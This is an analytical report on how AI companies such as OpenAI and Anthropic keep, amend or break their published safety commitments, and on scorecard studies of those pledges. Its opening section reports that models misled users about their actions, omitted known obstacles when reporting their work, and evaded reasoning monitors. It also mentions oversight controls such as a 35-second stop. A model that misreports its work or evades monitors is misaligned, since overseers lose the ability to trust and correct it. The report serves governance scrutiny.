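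The standard is also only partly public. The framework sets capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but not for deception. However, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that a model with Critical cyber capabilities needs "a very high standard for alignment", meaning it must reliably follow human intentions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both reached the Critical threshold, so GPT-6.1 Astra very probably did too. If it did, withholding it follows from the promise not to deploy such a model until the risks were sufficiently minimised. "Kept at a cost" is the best fit, though OpenAI did not publish in advance the score that GPT-6.1 Astra had to reach.

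### OpenAI's stricter requirements and GPT-6.2

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases, the detailed arguments that other high-risk industries use, an "aspirational north star". This is a statement of intent, so outsiders cannot yet hold OpenAI to it as they could to a dated promise.

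OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements for research, internal use and release to customers were slowing releases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes two of the controls. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops if monitoring detects that a model has got online. For research jobs, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The 35-second limit is specific enough to test, but only by someone with access to OpenAI's systems.

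The release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how little outsiders know about the standard its predecessor failed to meet. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section on "blocker deception", which concerns how a model reports obstacles in its work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

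OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misled users about its actions, then released GPT-6.2, which had also become worse at reporting one aspect of its work. The two decisions may be consistent, since GPT-6.1 Astra's deception could have been much more frequent or serious, and OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to GPT-6.2. To check whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard, outsiders would need their scores on the same tests and the minimum score OpenAI set before seeing the results.

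## AI safety frameworks compared version by version

When a company revises its safety framework, outsiders can compare the old and new texts and see which launches and test results came shortly before or after the change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy offers the most material. Anthropic published it in September 2023 as the first framework of its kind and had issued nine versions by July 2026.

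### The design of 2023

Anthropic built the first version from if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as giving real help with biological weapons, the company had to have matching safeguards ready. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 required stronger protection than ASL-2 against misuse and theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic later explained that it had left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

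The promise to pause until adequate safeguards were ready followed from this design. The opening sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

To notice in time that a threshold was near, Anthropic also promised to test its models at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. The tests had to leave a sixfold buffer below the threshold. A newly cleared model's effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the threshold by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5.

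### Looser tests and a changed footnote

In its October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed two shortfalls besides the late evaluation and the replaced test tasks described earlier. It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as step-by-step reasoning or repeated attempts. Both shortfalls could make a model look further from a threshold than it was. The first departed from a written rule, so it counts as "breached", although Anthropic judged the risk minimal.

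Version 2.0, which Anthropic issued with the review, replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates. It also replaced the preset tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. The company said it could not yet measure a buffer precisely and that preset tests might miss new risks. Those are good scientific reasons, but the change also made the promise harder for outsiders to check. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another early commitment, to define the tests for each safety level before building models of the level below.

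The most disputed timing is that of Anthropic's change to a footnote about its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had applied that standard.

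In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. This is more likely to happen through a jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. The argument is reasonable, but it did not depend on any recent event, and Anthropic had revised the same policy six weeks earlier without making this change. If Anthropic's security fell short of the old standard on launch day, the case is "amended first". Outsiders don't know whether it did, so they cannot determine the outcome.

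The rest of ASL-3 is the best evidence that the original design worked. Anthropic developed classifiers to block dangerous biological and chemical content, and it activated the safeguards without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. This counts as "kept at a cost", though the company described the cost as reasonable.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

On 24 February 2026, two days before it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

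| Feature | Before | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on rivals | Dropped as a general promise |
| Security against state-level thieves | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry | Dropped as Anthropic's own commitment |
| Threshold for automating an entry-level researcher | Anthropic had to argue in detail that it had contained the risks | No such threshold | Dropped |
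| ASL-3 protections | In force since May 2025 | Anthropic will maintain them whatever rivals do | Kept |
| Annual outside review of procedure | Promised | Promised | Kept |
| Risk Reports | One forerunner, in May 2025 | Every three to six months, including some unreleased models | Added |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public goals, not binding | Added |
| Matching a rival's better safeguard | None | "Significant effort" if the cost is comparable | Added |

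Anthropic moved Level 4 of a security standard into its recommendations, but did not weaken the safeguards it already had. The standard, developed by the research institute RAND, grades protection of model weights in five levels, and Level 4 is meant to stop theft by states. To show how hard the higher requirements were, Anthropic quoted RAND's view that Level 5 is "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise Level 5, but it is little evidence that Level 4 is too hard to promise.

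The promise had always been conditional. As GovAI points out, a footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" measures. If it did so, it would also press the US government to regulate.

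Version 3.0 reversed Anthropic's default. The company used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and promises stronger ones if rivals have them or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, because the policy no longer requires the stronger safeguards in that case. Anthropic admits this will happen in "many" situations.

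The new reports and goals have a short but fairly good record. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, ten days before the six-month deadline. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page document disclosed a gap in the company's classifiers that went unnoticed for 11 months. Classifiers are central to the ASL-3 protections, so the gap may have breached the firmest promise in the policy, depending on how much use went unscreened. But Anthropic reported the gap itself, in a document that the old policy did not require.

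The company also met a Roadmap goal early. It had promised to develop, by 1 January 2027, an automated method for finding jailbreaks that would at least match all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records completion on 6 October and preserves the original wording and date, so readers can see that the company did not lower the target first. However, Anthropic itself made the comparison between the method and the participants.

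Outside review has gone further than the text required. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) also published an updated review, which anticipated changes by Anthropic to the public report.

### The threshold for automated research

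Anthropic redefined one threshold three times in 2026 while its models were approaching it. Under the old policy, a lower threshold applied to any model that could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, which covered part of what the old policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

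The remaining threshold was much higher. Under the current wording, a model could meet it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also count it as met if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective compute by 9. At double the pace, two such years of progress fit into one, which multiplies effective compute by 81 (9 × 9).

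In April Anthropic clarified that the threshold referred to doubling progress in capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools kept progress steady while other factors slowed it down. Anthropic announced both changes, and the second makes some sense because the threshold is supposed to detect runaway acceleration, but each time the company chose the reading that was harder to meet.

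The July change took effect on July 8. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the company's models as of July 15, discloses the change in a section on the revised threshold. The report concluded that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two.

Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that METR saw an unredacted version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76 times instead of 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

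Readers cannot check either view fully. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but the public did not see most of the reasons for them.

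On 9 November Anthropic said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day it stated in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But they leave it unclear which promises now apply. For example, Anthropic must commission an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but the company has not named such a model.

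#### The pause of November 2026

Nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic paused some of its work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive wrote that it was necessary to "slow down enough" to build AI safely, although he still rejected stopping development altogether. The company postponed pre-training of its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

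These steps probably weaken Anthropic's competitive position. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei as saying that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so losing six weeks could use up much of a lead. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The announcement came in the month Anthropic went public, when it might have been expected to avoid disappointing investors, but its shares rose about 8 per cent that morning.

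The episode shows that a company may pause without having promised to, but Anthropic also chose the terms. Amodei recommends that the law impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than Anthropic's own 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He considers a case in which dangerous capabilities are six generations of models away. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add 84 days, while 60-day waits would add almost a year. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end them without amending its policy.

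Version 3.0 therefore does not yet fully count as "amended first". Anthropic deleted the old promise, but the label applies only if the company later makes a decision that the promise would have ruled out. The old policy required security against state-level theft only at higher thresholds like the one Anthropic has now declared met. If the company trains its next model in January without that level of security, the case will probably qualify.

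### What OpenAI and Google wrote about rivals

Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It scored models' risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Besides the release limit that applied to GPT-4o, it restricted further development to models that scored "high" or lower after safeguards.

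In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the four levels to two, High and Critical, and dropped persuasion from the areas covered by the framework. It also added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

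Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 defined "critical capability levels", at which models could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. In February 2025 the company added recommended security levels. It also wrote that some measures do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others do the same. Google thus distinguished its own plans from its recommendations to the industry a year before Anthropic did. It attracted much less criticism, perhaps because its earlier promises had been weaker.

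| Text | What lets the company relax or withhold safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe | A very rare case |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic would press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Left to the company's judgement |
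| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Public notice, no meaningful increase in overall risk, and stronger protection than the rival's |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No trigger needed for the strongest safeguards, which are recommendations | Anthropic must keep ASL-3 protections |

OpenAI's clause is the narrowest of those adopted since 2024. It is triggered by a rival's release, which outsiders can confirm, whereas Anthropic's 2024 footnote let the company act on its own forecast of what a rival was about to build. OpenAI must also give public notice, which makes it harder for the company to relax its rules unobserved. OpenAI still decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and whether the overall risk would increase.

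### Does amending a promise break it?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making commitments it could not later abandon.

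Karnofsky is right about the wording. Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure, and the footnotes show that the promise was conditional. But it put the "public commitment" in the policy's first sentence and the exception in a footnote. GovAI faults the company for not correcting the impression that the pause was binding. Anthropic also gained from its reputation, as Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Some may have turned down other jobs because they believed in a promise that was weaker than it looked.

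Critics regard that loss of trust as the main harm. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, said he doubted Anthropic partly because it had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that the company needed the changes for flexibility and had made costly choices for safety elsewhere. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz said he no longer takes such documents literally. He expects companies to change a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, but to be careful with a dangerous model that technically doesn't. He would still prefer them to abide by the threshold whenever a model crosses it.

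#### Whether a lone pause helps

Anthropic's first argument for the change is the collective action problem described earlier. Anthropic says a company that paused alone would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This objection is serious for a long pause but weaker for a short pause by the leading company, because a company four months ahead that stops for six weeks is still more than two months ahead.

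GovAI adds that a pause would credibly signal danger and might prompt governments to act. The events of 2026 loosely fit that idea. OpenAI paused some training in August, and Anthropic slowed its work in November. Anthropic may have been responding to OpenAI, or both may have been responding to the same advances in AI. Both companies accepted some delay without waiting for an agreement that covered all their rivals.

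#### Whether costly thresholds discourage honesty

Anthropic also argues that a company is tempted not to say it has crossed a threshold if it would then have to pause. Evidence on dangerous capabilities is often ambiguous, so this temptation is harder for outsiders to detect. For example, Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even an extensive laboratory trial left it unclear how dangerous they were.

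Suppose, using invented figures, that the evidence is ambiguous and a company expects to lose $100 million in reputation if it denies crossing a threshold and outsiders later prove it wrong. If declaring the crossing means a pause that costs $500 million, denial is cheaper. If it means $20 million of extra reports and audits, the company will probably declare it. The drawback of this solution is that the company becomes more candid because less happens when it admits the danger.

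The declaration of November 2026 supports Anthropic's argument to some extent. The company announced that it had met a threshold that carried fairly light consequences, based on forecasts it could have interpreted differently. But it was also subject to securities law, and misleading investors about a material risk can be expensive. In 2025 it activated ASL-3 despite uncertainty about the threshold, which is evidence against the argument. The temptation to deny that a threshold has been met may become decisive only when the consequences are much heavier than they were then.

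#### Why GovAI's authors became more positive

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked version 3.0 at first because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They changed their minds after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred an openly weaker promise with more disclosure, especially about models used only inside the company. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

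The comparison leaves out a fourth option. Anthropic could have moved the escape clause from the footnote to the main text and required an independent body to approve its use. That would have dealt with the competition problem while keeping the pause as the default. The body might have found it hard to assess rivals' conduct, but Anthropic faces the same difficulty under its current promises.

Williams and Freund still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". METR's reviews have since partly addressed the second concern. Williams and Freund also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed giving governments the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have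 the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's later draft bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

### Who can change the text, and when a change applies

Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it approves a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the Trust has no veto under the policy. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give advance notice. By comparison, it gave customers five weeks' notice of its latest usage policy.

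The policy also has no rule for decisions already under way. Three amendments took effect shortly before a related decision. A 90-day delay before any loosening takes effect would have kept the old text in force for each decision.

| Amendment | Related decision | Old text would have applied until |
|---|---|---|
| Wider exclusion of insiders, 14 May 2025 | First launch under ASL-3, 22 May 2025 | 12 August 2025 |
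| Removal of the entry-level researcher threshold, 24 February 2026 | Whether models after Opus 4.6 had crossed it | 25 May 2026 |
| Narrower definition of accelerated progress, 8 July 2026 | Risk assessment as of 15 July 2026 | 6 October 2026 |

Ninety days would not always be enough, because training and testing a model can take longer. A stricter rule would apply the old text to every model whose training began before the amendment. This would stop a company from changing a standard after seeing early results, but the company would have to follow two versions at once.

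Delay should apply only to changes that weaken the policy, because nobody benefits from waiting for a better safeguard. But many amendments weaken some parts of the policy and strengthen others. In version 3.4, Anthropic guaranteed fewer staff a fully unredacted Risk Report and began requiring itself to disclose every redaction in the public version. Someone outside management, such as the Trust, would have to decide which changes count as weakening the policy. The company would also need an exception for emergencies, such as a required safeguard turning out to be dangerous, and that exception could grow as Anthropic's first footnote did.

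Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Pre-training of its next model could begin the same month. If the company publishes the framework first and binds that model to it, outsiders can compare the company's decision about the model with a text written before the model's results were known.

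## Studies that score many companies against their commitments

Comparing versions of one company's framework shows when its promises changed, but doesn't cover companies that attract less scrutiny. Several research groups have therefore assessed many companies on the same questions, which avoids some of the news coverage's bias towards broken promises. But the scorers rely mostly on what companies choose to publish, so a high score partly reflects openness.

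### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the US government. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises cover red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They also cover labelling AI-generated audio and images, public reporting, research on social risks, and using AI on problems such as climate change (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

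Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, giving 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately decided each score, each giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6 per cent, which the paper describes as substantial agreement. If each scorer had awarded a point 53 per cent of the time, roughly the final rate, they would have agreed on about half the decisions by chance (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). On that assumption, their actual agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They settled the other 117 decisions by discussion, so small differences between companies, such as OpenAI's one-indicator lead over Anthropic, mean little.

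### From a promise to a percentage

Under the fourth commitment, companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses in AI systems, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues scored this with two indicators, one for creating a new scheme and one for extending an old one. Four companies earned the first point and seven earned the second, for a total of 11 points out of a possible 32, or 34 per cent.

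But the promise was to create a new programme "or" extend an existing one, so either action would have satisfied it. Google received half marks because it had extended a programme instead of creating one, and Inflection received half marks because it had created one but had no existing programme to extend. If a company needs only one of the two points, eight of the 16 kept the promise, and the score rises from 34 to 50 per cent.

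Neither figure measures the quality of the schemes. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as jailbreaks from their bounties. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the commitment was worded vaguely enough for such a bounty to comply. He also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models. But Wang and colleagues, citing a 2023 company document, gave OpenAI full marks for a bounty that they said covered model issues. The dates do not obviously explain the conflict between the two accounts.

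### Who scored well

OpenAI scored 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score was just over 50 per cent. The order depends partly on the weighting, since public reporting has seven indicators and bounties have two. If the eight commitments counted equally, Microsoft would rank above Google.

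Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored zero. The paper's detailed results put the average at 23 per cent because they give full marks by default to Palantir, a software company that, as far as the researchers knew, did not develop frontier models. The 17 per cent figure counts Palantir as zero. Without Palantir, the average is 18 per cent.

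The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the other companies. These two comparisons largely overlap, because all six Forum members signed in July. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored 37 per cent, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early mattered less than whatever the Forum members had in common.

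The scoring method explains part of the link between Forum membership and higher scores. Companies could earn two of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum, because its members share non-public information about safety. Without those two indicators, members average 73 per cent and other companies 42 per cent. The gap shrinks only from 34 percentage points to 30, so most of it must have another cause.

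How well the pledge fitted a company's work explains the scores better than size does. The White House limited the July text to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others, most of which the first signatories had built. Those companies already had systems to red-team and weights to protect, while Adobe and Salesforce had less reason to do such work. Apple and Nvidia were among the largest companies in the world and scored 13 and 50 per cent, while Anthropic was far smaller and scored 80.

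The early signatories may also have been more committed. Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' business practices were already closer to the promises. If so, the companies might have earned many of their points without signing anything. Nobody has scored the companies as they were before July 2023, so there is no baseline.

### What a zero or a one means

A score of zero often means only that a company has not clearly disclosed what it does. IBM sells clients the kinds of security services that would protect model weights, but it scored zero because it had not clearly disclosed that it used them on its own models. Companies also have a reason to withhold details about their security, since those details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues answer that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weights, so some disclosure must be possible.

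Other zeros reflect strict criteria. OpenAI and Microsoft launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI received no point for helping citizens understand the technology. The researchers decided that the fund covered what AI can do but not its nature, limits and effects. None of the 16 companies earned that point.

A score of one can be as hard to interpret as a zero. Every company earned a point for describing what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Adobe earned points for its work on labelling digital content, but it had co-founded an initiative to do this in 2019, four years before it made the promise. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

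Some promises did not fit the companies that made them. Labelling AI-generated audio and images received the highest average score, 92 per cent, partly because eight companies made no models of that kind and automatically received full marks. The other eight averaged about 84 per cent. Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, so a promise to guard unreleased weights only protects them until release. The researchers judged Microsoft by Phi-4, a fairly small model that may not have been powerful enough for the July text to cover, so the points Microsoft lost for red-teaming may not reflect breaches.

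Most scores of zero belong under "cannot be determined", and very few scores of one would qualify as "kept at a cost", because the researchers did not ask what any action had cost the company.

### The Seoul frameworks

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, which outsiders could easily check. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the frameworks had to define thresholds of intolerable risk. Companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

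Four companies later joined the original 16 signatories. METR counts 12 companies that have published frameworks, and its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that have not, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* also records no framework from Mistral or Z.ai, more than a year after the deadline. The Mistral and Z.ai cases both count as "breached".

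The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test by asking whether companies had met every component of the promise. In February 2025 it found that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not. Meta therefore passes on METR's list but fails on The Midas Project's, which is possible because a company can publish a framework that lacks something it promised to include.

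Later amendments also make the pledge harder to track. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped their promise to pause. Some of the revised promises depend on what competitors do, an exception that Freshfields' summary of the Seoul text does not mention. Each company sets the thresholds in its own framework, so it can change what the shared pledge requires of it and still count as having published a framework.

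### The election accord of 2024

In February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI-generated election content. Their eight commitments included assessing their models for election risks, detecting and labeling deceptive content, and telling the public what they had done. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies had reported.

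The companies had three chances to report. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, and 85 per cent gave him some information. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website that September. When the Brennan Center, a policy institute, asked for more information in December, 12 of the 27 replied. Companies may have taken a senator's letter more seriously than a non-profit's request, though the US election was also over by then. Across the three rounds, they addressed an average of 66 per cent of their commitments.

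The Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not reported, and accepted the companies' claims without checking them. It then kept each company's best rating from the three rounds, which raised some results considerably. Amazon met three commitments according to its reply to Warner, but five in the combined rating. The centre marked a promise "not applicable" where it did not suit a company, such as policing election content for Arm, which designs processors. That seems fairer than giving full marks by default, as Wang and colleagues did.

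The Brennan Center (2025) gave Adobe and Anthropic the same totals on the accord: four commitments met, three partly met and one not met. On the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues gave Adobe 37 per cent and Anthropic 80 per cent. The accord covered faked content, which suited Adobe's long experience with labelling images, while many of the White House indicators covered tests and safeguards for advanced models.

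The two studies also score Anthropic differently on similar promises. The Brennan Center rated Anthropic's technology against deceptive content as only partly meeting the commitment, because the company had not mentioned a tool for identifying where content came from. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for labelling because it makes no audio or image models, so a reader who saw only the score might wrongly think it had an excellent labelling system.

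Just Security criticised the accord for lacking concrete benchmarks. In its reply to Warner, the social network X said that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific mechanism. The Brennan Center had to decide for itself how much such a statement should count, because there was no agreed measure of progress.

### The AI Safety Index

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic did best, with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

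The index grades companies on their safety practices and only incidentally on whether they kept their promises. Mistral and DeepSeek both received an F for safety frameworks, although only Mistral had promised to publish one. The institute also considers whether companies answered its survey and whether they endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now, though few had promised to do either.

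An overall grade can also hide the event that matters most to someone checking a promise. Anthropic received a C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, although it dropped its general promise to pause in between. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the company's relative strength in other areas kept its overall grade unchanged. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened pledges, which was more informative than the grades.

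The table compares companies across the studies. The index awards up to 4.3 points, the equivalent of an A+.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Seoul framework | Index grade for safety frameworks, 2026 | Index points overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C+ | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | B- | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | Published | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | Published | C- | 1.32 |
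| xAI | Did not sign | Published | D | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Not published | D- | 0.88 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published | F | 0.33 |

The four companies that appear in both the White House study and the index rank in nearly the same order in each. OpenAI and Anthropic swap the top two places, and Meta comes last. Their scores differ much more. OpenAI received 83 per cent of the available points in the White House study and 53 per cent in the index. Wang and colleagues gave it full marks for red-teaming because its documents described the required tests. The index reviewers also asked who did the testing and when. They found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed that it had finished some outside testing only after wide internal use.

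xAI and Z.ai produce a sharper conflict. xAI published the framework it had promised and Z.ai did not, yet Z.ai has more points in the index. One reason is that the reviewers also considered actual harm, and they criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others, including minors.

The studies also treat secrecy differently. The Future of Life Institute left out spending on weight security because companies rarely disclose it, while Wang and colleagues scored silence about model weights as zero. The 17 per cent average, the best-known result of the White House study, is therefore one of the hardest to confirm.

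### Specific wording and outside checks

Companies' scores can depend heavily on the scorer's criteria. One White House pledge covered both empowering trust and safety teams and advancing AI safety research. Of the 16 companies scored, 2 earned the point for teams and 12 earned the point for research. The researchers required evidence that a named team had resources and authority to award the first point, but accepted some published research or a safety tool for the second. Different but equally reasonable criteria could have reversed the result.

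The Seoul deadline left much less room for scorers to disagree. METR, The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute used different methods and still agreed that Mistral had not done what it promised. Specific wording therefore makes a verdict more reliable, but these studies don't show that companies keep specific promises more often. Labelling, bounties and model weight security are among the more concrete White House commitments, and one of them has the highest average score while the other two have the lowest.

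None of the scorers carried out an external audit. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official company reports are true. In its survey, Meta said it had substantially implemented its safety framework, while OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. Scores based only on these answers would have favored Meta, but the reviewers graded OpenAI's framework higher. The Brennan Center proposes that companies that sign future accords pay into a common fund for audits, supervised by independent experts. This would make auditors somewhat more independent of the companies they check, though they would also need access to internal files.

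There is little evidence that a low score changes what a company does. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place between the last two editions of the index after publishing a more detailed framework, but the law may have had more influence on that decision than the earlier score. The institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

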